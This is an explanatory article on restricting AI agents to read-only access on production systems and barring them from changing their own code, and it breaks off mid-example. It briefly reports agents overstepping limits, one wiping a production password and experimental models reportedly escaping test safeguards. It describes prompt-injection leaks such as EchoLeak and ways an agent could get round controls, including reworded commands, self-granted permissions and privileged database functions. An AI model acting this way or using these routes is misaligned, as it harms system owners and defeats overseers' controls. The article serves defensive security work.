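# Read-only access for AI agents to production systems, and limits on agents changing their own code

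## What the two restrictions are

AI agents are language models that can use tools to search logs, query databases, run commands and edit files. Organisations that let agents work with live systems commonly place two restrictions on them. Read-only access lets an agent view data, logs and settings but not create, change or delete them. A ban on self-modification stops it from altering the software and settings that govern its own behaviour. Both are usually starting points, and an organisation may grant more rights as its safeguards prove reliable.

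The worry behind these restrictions is practical. Steve Yegge, a programmer quoted by Willison (2025), gave an agent access to his Google Cloud production systems, and it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". In Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), unnamed banking and industry sources said US banks were narrowing their in-house agents' credentials and the systems those agents may reach.

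### From a question to the production database

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program that the model can ask for by name, such as a log search or a database query. A separate program, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and applies any limits.

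Suppose an engineer at an online shop types "why did checkout fail last night?" The harness combines the message with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from earlier sessions and the conversation so far, and sends the combined text to the model. The model can only return text, and here it returns a structured request to search the checkout service's logs for errors after midnight. The harness parses the request, runs the search and appends the results to the conversation. The errors point to the payments table, so the model's next output is a database query.

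The harness passes that query to the production database with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity and carries a set of permissions. The database checks that this identity may read the payments table, then returns the rows. A few rounds later, the model produces an ordinary answer, such as that a security certificate expired at ten past one, and the harness shows it to the engineer.

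The model never accesses the database directly. Every action goes through other software, which can reject it. If the model had next output a command to delete the stuck orders, either the harness or the database could have rejected it.

Mun (2026), in *When writing the code is the easy part*, described how read-only access works at Envoy, which sells visitor sign-in and building-security software. An engineer files a request, and a colleague's approval opens access for a short period. Questions then go through an internal tool interface to read-only replicas, which are copies of the production databases. The interface replaces customer data with consistent stand-ins, so the model can match records belonging to the same person without receiving the person's name. Mun says that finding out why something broke used to take an hour and several teams, and now usually takes a minute or two. These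 are an engineering manager's round figures on a company blog, with no stated method, but they explain why companies want agents to have access to production data.

### Where an agent works, and what it does there

A production system is the live software, servers and data that customers or staff depend on. A staging environment is a separate copy for trials, where a mistake does not touch live data. Programmers write code on a third kind of system, their own machines. A laptop is often not the safest place to run an agent, though it may look like it. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) points out that an agent on a laptop runs under the user's account, so it can open whatever the user can, including the keys for deploying to production, which are in the same folders as the code. An agent may therefore have access to production that nobody meant to give it.

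A staging copy of a system is also separate only if nothing in it gives access to the original. The banks that Reuters covered are isolating their test environments from day-to-day banking systems for this reason, after experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and got into other organisations' systems.

Staging also has drawbacks. In *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install*, a thread on the support forum of the forum-software company Discourse, a team member recommended a duplicate site without sensitive data over a read-only login to the live one, but conceded that somebody has to keep the copy's configuration matched to the live site's and that some faults appear only in production. A checkout failure under real traffic could easily be one of them. Read-only access to production is a compromise for such cases, because the agent can see the real fault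 but cannot make it worse by editing anything.

Everything an agent does in these places is reading, writing or executing. Reading means viewing data, logs or settings. Writing means creating, changing or deleting data, code, settings or infrastructure, and write access is the permission to do so. Executing means running a program or command, and it overlaps with the other two because a command may read or write. For example, the Unix command `find` lists files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code includes `find` among the commands that run without a prompt, but in manual mode Claude Code asks before running it with `-delete`.

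Guidance from the University of Vermont notes that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a command it runs, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. An agent that has no editing tool but can run any command is therefore not effectively read-only unless the underlying system blocks writes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that in the read-only setting for interactive use, the coding agent Codex needs a person's approval to run commands, as well as to edit files or access the network.

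### Credentials, instructions and enforced limits

In the checkout example, the engineer asks only for an explanation. But if the harness holds an administrator's database password, the agent could still delete the stuck orders, either to be helpful or because of a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a log line, and the agent follows it as an instruction. If the credential permits only reading, the database rejects the deletion in both cases. Qovery, an infrastructure software vendor, says in its documentation that a command can never do more than its token allows, so a read-only token protects the system whatever commands are on the approved list.

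Government agencies reason the same way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. Least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions its task needs, aims to prevent a patching agent from being able to delete logs. It also reduces the blast radius, which is everything that a single mistake or compromise could damage.

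An organisation might instead write "do not change anything" into the agent's instructions. The model receives that sentence as text, along with the user's message and the output of every tool. Pirch and colleagues treat such instructions as suggestions, since only the model applies them and later text can override them. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), two Microsoft engineers, reached the same view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. They write in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that putting an instruction in a prompt cannot guarantee that the agent will follow it. With an enforced limit, software other than the model blocks the action. At Envoy, according to Mun, the tool has no commands for writing or deleting, and the database account could not perform those actions anyway.

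Instructions are still useful because they reduce how often an agent attempts something forbidden, but they need to be distinguished from enforced controls. Users may have trouble telling the two apart in a folder of configuration files. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* sorts the files that steer Codex: one holds hard runtime controls, another restricts commands, and `AGENTS.md` and `SKILL.md` contain natural-language instructions.

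Enforcement also varies in strength. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, because the rule matches a command's text and not its effect. A database that denies write permission blocks the write however the command is phrased. Limits on reading can be weaker still. Duke University found that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a user's computer regardless of configuration, although OpenAI's documentation described this access as configurable.

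Some limits make the agent wait for approval instead of blocking the action. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access, which the operating system should enforce, from when it must ask permission. Azure SRE Agent uses both kinds of control. According to Mehta and Agarwal, it reads without supervision and needs a person's approval to write, and the system blocks deletions. Requiring approval for changes creates a propose-and-apply split, in which the agent drafts a change and a person or a separate system decides whether it takes effect.

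### What counts as an agent's own code

"An agent may not change its own code" can mean several things, depending on which layer of software the speaker has in mind.

| Layer | What it contains | What a change might look like at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | The software that the agent works on | A fix to the checkout page |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop, supplies tools and applies limits | Removal of the step that asks a person before a write |
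| Instructions, settings and memory | Standing instructions, configuration files, notes that carry over between sessions | A note that failed orders are safe to delete |
| Permissions and logs | What the agent's credentials allow, and the record of what it did | Write access to the payments table, or a missing log entry |
| Model | The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training code | A new version of the model with different habits |

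A ban on self-modification usually covers the harness, the settings, and the permissions and logs. These layers keep the other limits in place. For example, a read-only agent that can edit its permissions can give itself write access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges and giving them no write access to logs. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Microsoft's engineers placed the harness outside the virtual machine in which the agent's code runs. The agent has full control inside that machine and can install packages, but it shares no file system with the software that sets its policy and fetches its credentials. The first item on Mehta and Agarwal's checklist for such platforms is whether the agent can inspect, modify or bypass that software.

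Coding agents need more specific write restrictions because their settings are often stored inside the project they are editing. By default, OpenAI keeps the `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, even where Codex may write to everything around them. Anthropic does not let a user's ordinary allow rules approve writes to Claude Code's configuration folder in advance. It exempts the agent's memory files in normal sessions, and a mode that bypasses permission checks also removes the prompts for protected files. Neither company's list of protected paths includes the main file of project instructions, which is `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code.

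So the agent can still change part of the layer of instructions, settings and memory. It needs to write to its memory, or it would have to relearn the shop's systems every morning. But memory affects later behaviour, and Pirch and colleagues caution that an error or a planted falsehood can persist there. They also studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and its relatives, which take the opposite approach. These agents can extend themselves by installing third-party add-ons or modifying their own code, and their users value them for it.

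The model layer matters mainly to companies that train models. An ordinary company typically rents its model as a remote service, so it has no weights for an agent to alter.

Editing product code is different from editing the agent's own code. When an agent repairs the shop's checkout page, it changes the code it was assigned to work on and leaves its own limits as they were. Programmers can review the edit as they would a colleague's, and a company may encourage such work while forbidding any change to the harness. The distinction is less clear in two situations. If the company's product is itself an agor a model, the product code and the agent's own code may be the same files. If accepted code goes live automatically, an agent that is allowed to accept its own edits has write access to production, even if its database credential permits only reading.

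### What the evidence has to answer

Documentation like that cited so far describes what a control should do. Incident reports, experiments and observed practice are needed to establish how often it works and what its drawbacks are. The most basic question is whether withholding write access prevents harm that would otherwise occur. The second is what harm remains possible. Even a read-only login to a Discourse site exposes private messages, hashed passwords and keys to other services, according to the thread *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install*. The third is how much useful work the restrictions prevent. Mehta and Agarwal object that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still running the system one click at a time. The last is when an organisation can safely relax the limits. The official advice is to begin with low-risk tasks, but it doesn't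 specify how much success, or what kind, an agent should have before it first gets write permission.

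## The security argument for read-only access, and its limits

The case for read-only access rests on four premises:

1. An agent will sometimes attempt something harmful, by mistake or because someone has tricked it.
2. No training, instruction or filter brings the chance of this down to zero.
3. The agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do.
4. The worst damage comes from changing or deleting things.

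If these claims hold, an organisation can remove most of the risk by withholding write access, without waiting for a better model. Evidence can count against any of them. For example, a filter that stopped every attack would refute the claim about filters. The claim about changes and deletions is the weakest, because an agent can do serious harm by reading alone. The claim about permissions fails when an agent can use someone else's permissions.

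### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The idea of limiting damage through permissions dates from when many people shared one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One was least privilege, which they valued mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a permission is misused, because fewer programs hold it. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, gives a program no access until someone grants it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that nobody may notice.

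Starting an agent with read-only access and adding write permissions one at a time fits both principles. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may show that the violation doesn't matter.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how someone else can end up using that authority. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let it write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system found that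 the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and couldn't specify which one it was using for which file. If the licence had covered only the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Least privilege therefore makes a confused deputy less dangerous but doesn't end the confusion. Hardy proposed attaching the authority to the request. The user gives the compiler a token for one output file, and the compiler uses that token to write the user's output and a separate one to write its statistics.

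The hypothetical patching agent described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is also a confused deputy, because an insider who wasn't allowed to delete firewall logs used the agent's permission to delete them. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have prevented the patching, since installing software requires write access. The agent needs permission to write to program files but not to logs.

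Losing logs is worse than losing most files of the same size, because logs can hold the evidence of a breach. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that record breaches instead of preventing them, and observe that a clever attacker can erase the record too. An insider who gets an agent to delete firewall logs may be trying to hide something else.

In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The audit log looks normal because every action carries the agent's identity. Least privilege would limit the loss and make the fraud easier to detect, because a payment from an agent with no payment rights would stand out.

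### Why agents make the problem more pressing

A conventional program does what its author wrote, so an administrator can work out in advance which permissions it needs. A phone app, for example, has a fixed set of functions and requests permissions to match. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent's minimum permissions can't be known in advance, because they depend on what the user asks it to do. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work, that a job is done. The agent needs to open one page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write at all. Deriving the minimum permissions from a request remains an open research problem, especially once the agent has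 read text from strangers.

An administrator who must choose an agent's permissions beforehand will be tempted to grant enough for every task that might come up. Read-only access is a blunt way to avoid this. It doesn't let the agent post a comment on an issue, and it gives more access than the agent needs to summarize one, since it usually lets the agent read every other issue as well. But the administrator can set it without knowing what anyone will ask next.

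Agents also read material written by outsiders. An agent may therefore accept a whole instruction from someone it was never meant to serve, whereas Hardy's compiler accepted a file name from its user. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this happens because models cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. At the online shop, a customer can type anything into an order's delivery notes, and an agent investigating failed orders will read it.

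Agents' speed makes both problems harder to catch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. An agent working through a list of tables could run the wrong deletion on all of them before anyone notices, whereas an engineer doing the same work may catch the mistake after the first table.

A good enough filter would weaken the case for restricting permissions, and vendors sell products that claim to detect malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of those that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security because attackers can try again. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 tries. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests,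 an attacker will look for the other 1%.

Filters that stop nearly all known attacks can still fail when an attacker adapts to them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises an October 2025 study by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues, which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The attacks adapted to each defence over many rounds and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In a separate competition, 500 human participants defeated all 12. These results concern particular defences from 2025, so they don't give a failure rate for a current agent. But they show that a low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will handle a new one. A database that refuses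 writes will keep refusing them however many times an attacker tries.

### An estimate of expected loss

A simple formula shows where each kind of safeguard acts:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × average damage per harmful action

Better models and filters lower the chance that an action is harmful, and rate limits lower the number of actions. Permissions mostly affect how much damage a harmful action does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a month and one in 1,000 is harmful. With write access, the average harmful action costs $5,000, because most are trivial but a few destroy orders. With read-only access, the average is $100, mainly for engineers' time.

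| Arrangement (invented figures) | Actions a month | Chance of harm per action | Average damage | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Read-only access, same model | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $200 |
| Write access, better model | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $5,000 | $200 |

Read-only access cuts the expected loss by 98%, even though the model makes just as many mistakes. The shop can make this change itself. To get the same reduction while keeping write access, it would have to wait for someone else to build a model that makes mistakes one-fiftieth as often.

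Some of the formula's omissions favour read-only access. It uses average damage, which suits accidents. But an attacker who controls the agent will choose the most damaging action available, so the relevant figure is the maximum damage, which the agent's permissions determine.

The formula's other omissions weaken the case for read-only access. A company that thinks its read-only agent is safe may use it much more, and at 100,000 actions a month, the agent's expected loss is back to $10,000. The formula also ignores the cost of problems the agent isn't allowed to fix. If it finds the cause of an outage at three in the morning, the shop still loses sales until an engineer wakes up and fixes it.

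The most doubtful number is the $100, since it assumes that reading is nearly harmless.

### What an agent can damage by reading

Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Security specialists now usually call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. Read-only access protects each to a very different degree.

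It does most for integrity, because the database rejects an agent's attempted change whatever prompted it. Nobody has to have foreseen the particular mistake.

Read-only access does little for confidentiality, because an agent that can read data already has the permission it needs to leak it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975, using the example of a tax adviser who needs to see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that few systems kept any control over information after releasing it, and that the mechanisms for doing so were incomplete.

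An AI assistant can leak data without having permission to change it. The security company Aim Security found a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email containing instructions that the recipient never saw. When Copilot processed the email, it retrieved other information and put it into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and no step required permission to edit or delete the organisation's data.

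*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the breakdown of the higher score, which lists a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and no impact on availability. A read-only rule alone helps least against this kind of attack, because the main harm is exposing data rather than changing it.

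Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. The demonstration is good evidence that such leaks are possible in a widely used product, but it does not show how often they happen. The repair was slow. According to The Decoder, Microsoft received the warning in January 2025 and issued a first fix in April, but further problems appeared in May. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists another information-disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in October 2025.

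*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The outgoing request came from the AI service's computers, so a company monitoring its employees' machines might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims.

Now suppose one harmful action in a hundred at the shop exposes customer data, at a cost of $200,000. Both agents can read the data, so both carry this risk. The expected monthly loss becomes about $13,900 with write access and $4,200 with read-only access. Withholding write permission now cuts the expected loss by 70% instead of 98%, and most of the remaining loss comes from leaks. These numbers are also invented, but leaks could easily make up an even larger share of the loss at a company with sensitive records.

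An agent with read-only access may still be able to read credentials that allow further access. Three of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues describe led coding agents to disclose passwords, access keys or other secrets from files or settings they could reach. The attackers had planted instructions in ordinary working material, such as a code file or a ticket in a task tracker. These agents were not strictly read-only, since they could also run commands or contact outside services, and in one case the developer had switched off the approval step. But they obtained the secrets by reading. If a configuration file contains an administrator's password, a read-only agent that opens it could gain write access. How much damage is possible then depends on whether the agent, or whoever receives the password, can use it.

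Read-only access only partly protects availability. The agent cannot switch off a server or delete an index, but its reads can still overload a system. A query that compares every order with every log entry could slow the live database enough to stop customers checking out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical group of agents that repeatedly revise their plans and pass unclear tasks to one another until the extra tool calls strain the system. They also warn of attackers who deliberately send agents work that consumes memory and computing time. Their remedies include rate limits, which restrict how many actions an agent can take without changing its permissions. Envoy points its agent at copies of the production databases, which would also keep a heavy query away from the live one.

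The remaining harm occurs when a person acts on what the agent reports. The agencies note that language models produce plausible answers to questions beyond their knowledge, and that an agent with tools may rely on information from the model's training without indicating this. Suppose the shop's agent reports that 4,000 stuck orders are duplicates and safe to delete. An engineer deletes them, but the orders were real. The database allowed the deletion because the engineer was authorised. In effect the engineer has become the confused deputy, using administrator's rights to act on a mistaken report or on a planted instruction that the agent repeated.

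Even so, the arrangement is safer than letting the agent delete the orders, if the engineer checks its recommendations. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such arrangements to a safe-deposit box with two keys, where no single accident or deception is enough to compromise the contents. If the engineer would catch four bad recommendations in five, the chance of harm falls to a fifth of what it would be without the check, but it doesn't fall at all if the engineer approves whatever the agent proposes.

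### Rules that limit combinations of rights

Several of these failures have the same cause. Read access can be fairly safe or dangerous, depending on what else the agent can do. Two rules from 2025 therefore restrict combinations of permissions.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by fetching the private data and sending it out. When the details of EchoLeak were published, Willison pointed out that it combined all three conditions. The outside channel may not be obvious. Data can leave in the web address of an image that is loaded or a link that a user clicks.

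A read-only agent on a production system often has two of the ingredients already. Its job is to read private data, and the logs and orders it reads contain text from strangers. The shop therefore needs to check whether the agent can send anything out. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the outgoing path, which is easier than training a model to ignore malicious instructions.

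The trifecta does not cover attacks that destroy data. An agent with no outside channel avoids the trifecta but could still follow a planted instruction to delete the orders. Willison acknowledged this gap when he praised a later rule that covers it.

That rule is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

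- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties within one session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties under strict conditions. For example, an agent might search the internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems.

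The third property treats writing and communicating as equivalent, which is the main difference from a plain read-only rule. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can change some production systems without a person approving each step, as long as filters admit only material from trusted authors. A read-only rule would forbid that agent but permit one that reads customers' messages, looks up private records and opens web pages, which Meta would not allow to run unsupervised.

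| What the agent can do | Plain read-only rule | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data and strangers' text, and open any web address | Allows it | Warns against it | Requires supervision |
| Read private data and strangers' text, with no way to send anything out | Allows it | No objection | Allows it |
| Change production systems, reading only trusted material | Forbids it | No objection | Allows it |
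| Change production systems after reading strangers' text, with no private data and no outside channel | Forbids it | No objection | Requires supervision |

Neither newer rule can replace least privilege. Both concern attackers, but the internal coding agent could delete the orders by mistake without reading any untrusted text. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and does not deal with agents' errors or excessive permissions.

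Some of the pairs that the Rule of Two accepts may also be unsafe. The rule allows an agent to take untrustworthy input and change things if it can't reach anything sensitive. Suppose an agent reads public comments and can edit the shop's help pages. An instruction planted in a comment could make it publish a false address for refunds. The rule prohibits this setup only if someone has classed the help pages as sensitive.

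An agent that diagnoses production faults can hardly avoid reading untrusted text, because the evidence of a fault is full of it. Read-only access with no outgoing connection is the combination that satisfies all three rules. The agent could still strain production systems with heavy queries or give bad advice.

### Permissions spread across several agents

All these rules apply to one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run several that pass work to each other. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one can then miss the important risk. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access. Or an agent may write something that a second agent reads and acts on, which in practice gives the first some use of the second's permissions.

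Parisel maps this by drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a place that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages directly, provided their permissions reach far enough across the organisation to matter. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, plus everything that the agents reachable by following the arrows may do.

To decide what reaches far enough, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources as a tree, with the whole enterprise at depth 0 and divisions and departments below it. The distance between two resources is

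distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The further up the tree the two meet, the larger the distance. In Parisel's invented company, the finance and engineering departments meet at depth 1. For sensitive resources F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources in the same finance unit meet at depth 3 and are only about 0.014 apart. The company sets its threshold at the distance between finance and engineering, so influence that crosses that boundary gets an arrow and influence inside the finance unit does not.

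In the example, the map reveals a problem with one pair of agents. The first agent puts evidence into a review queue, and the second reads the queue and decides whether to release something the first is seeking access to. Each agent's permissions are modest and would probably pass a review, but together they let the first agent influence the decision about its own access. Parisel calls this decision manipulation.

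Under the theory, a simple read-only policy does not block every way one agent can influence another. An agent that writes nothing at all cannot influence another through a shared file or queue, but Parisel counts direct messages as influence in both directions, because even a reply can carry a planted instruction. Suppose the shop splits its work between a diagnosis agent with read-only access and a repair agent that can write. If a customer's delivery note contains an instruction and the diagnosis agent includes it in a report, the repair agent can carry it out without the diagnosis agent ever having write access.

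This pair could pass the Rule of Two if someone checked each agent separately. The diagnosis agent reads untrusted text and private data but cannot change anything. The repair agent can change sensitive systems but takes instructions only from the diagnosis agent, which the company trusts. Together they have all three properties, so the check has to cover both agents as one system.

Parisel cautions that the map assumes the worst about every connection, and that an arrow does not prove that one agent can command another or that anyone has exploited the path. The company in the example is fictional, and the result depends heavily on the threshold that the security team picks. A low threshold in a firm where most agents can message each other might flag more pairs than anyone could review. The map is still more useful than a list of each agent's permissions for deciding where to look. The Australian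 Signals Directorate and its partners recommend strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. At the shop, that would mean treating the diagnosis agent's report as untrusted text and having someone other than the repair agent decide whether to act on it.

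## How read-only access is enforced

When the online shop's agent tries to delete an order, its request passes through several layers of software, any of which can refuse it. The table lists these layers, roughly from weakest to strongest. The first few work only if the model or the harness behaves as intended, while the last few can refuse a write even if both have failed.

| Where the refusal happens | What enforces it | What can defeat it by accident |
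|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Only the model | Later text, or a task that seems to call for a change |
| The list of tools shown to the agent | The harness or the tool provider's server | Another tool that can do the same job |
| A label marking a tool as read-only | Any program that chooses to act on the label | A wrong label |
| A filter that blocks listed commands | The harness | A command that nobody thought to list |
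| The token's scope | The service that accepts the token | A broader token left over from another task |
| The database role | The database server | A function that runs with its owner's rights |
| The cloud account's deny policy | The cloud provider | A tool that the provider doesn't run |
| A replica that cannot accept writes | The database server | The replica taking over as the main database |

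### Tool lists, labels and command filters

Removing `delete_order` from an agent's list of tools restricts what the agent can do if the harness blocks tools that aren't on the list and the agent has no command line or general database tool to use instead.

Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool provider runs an MCP server, which describes its tools to the harness and carries out the calls. GitHub's server lets an operator choose which tools it offers (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* also describes a read-only mode that disables write tools even when another setting would enable them.

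The server code in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* shows that, in this mode, the server keeps only the tools whose `readOnlyHint` label is true. If a programmer forgets to label a tool, the server drops it, which is inconvenient but safe, but the server keeps any write tool that a programmer labels as read-only by mistake.

MCP has three other optional yes-or-no labels, which record whether a tool can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The standard doesn't enforce any of the four. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains on its blog that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The project suggests using labels from a trusted server to decide which calls need confirmation, and leaving guarantees to controls that don't depend on anyone's honesty. Labels can also be wrong by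 accident. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description and its code may come to differ because the documentation isn't kept up to date.

Many tools have no labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools from servers they could reach in the official MCP registry in July 2026. They found that 26.0% were unlabelled, but one publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Without that publisher, 47.2% were unlabelled. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports 58.8% for a smaller sample of 2,766 tools, in which each server had labels on either all its tools or none. Under the standard, a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool can write and may destroy data. A harness that follows this rule will restrict roughly half the tools from publishers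 other than the one that supplied 45%, including any unlabelled tools that only read.

The labels matter more as agents get more tools that can change things. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

The usual control for agents with a command line is a command filter. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a common design in which the harness blocks commands on one list, runs those on a second list without asking, and sends everything else to a person or another model for a decision. As with Claude Code's rule against `git push`, a differently worded command can get past such a filter. Most of the real blocklists that Chen and Lin tested missed commands with the same effect as ones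 they blocked.

### What a token allows

A token's scope is the set of actions that a service will accept from whoever presents the token. The service checks the scope itself, so neither the model nor the harness can skip the check.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example in which a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope. The agent gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them on every repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools.

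Hiding the other 38 tools would not change the token's permissions, so any other program that got hold of it could still use it to write. A fine-grained token that can only read the one repository solves this, because GitHub itself rejects the writes. But people keep the broad token because their next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

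Even a well-chosen scope can be too coarse. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a scope such as `email.send` lets an agent send email but doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

### A PostgreSQL role that can only read

Suppose the shop keeps its orders and payments in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. An administrator creates a role, which is a database account, for the agent:

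```
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders, shop.payments TO shop_agent;
```

The first command creates the login. The second lets the role look things up in `shop`, a named group of tables and functions, and the third lets it read two of the tables. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only a new table's owner or a superuser can do anything with it until someone grants further rights. Adding, changing and deleting rows each require a separate privilege, and the administrator has granted none.

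If the agent sends `DELETE FROM shop.orders`, the server checks the role's privileges on that table, finds only SELECT and returns an error. The agent can't grant itself the missing privilege, because normally only the owner or a superuser can do that. An administrator could still undo the restriction by making `shop_agent` a member of the role that owns the tables, since members can inherit the owner's right to change or drop them.

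Some administrators use a session setting instead:

```
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

This makes the role's transactions read-only by default. (A transaction is a group of commands that succeed or fail together.) But a user can turn the setting off with one command or explicitly start a read-write transaction, as Lane (2014) pointed out in *Creating a role with read only privileges*, a message to a PostgreSQL mailing list. Lane thought the setting might prevent accidental changes but called it "certainly no form of security restriction". It may be worse at preventing accidents with an agent than with a person, since an agent that gets a read-only transaction error could turn the setting off as routine troubleshooting.

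The grant restricts the agent because the agent can't change it without someone else's authority. A session setting can work the same way if the database is built for it. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a setting for its hosted databases that, once set to `locked`, nobody can change until the session ends. An administrator can apply the `locked` value to every future connection by a particular user.

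The SELECT-only role has a less obvious gap. Suppose the shop's support staff need to cancel orders, but the administrator doesn't want them editing the table freely. The administrator writes a function called `cancel_order` and marks it `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's privileges. As PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* warns, every role may execute a new function by default. The agent can therefore send this command:

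```
SELECT shop.cancel_order(4127);
```

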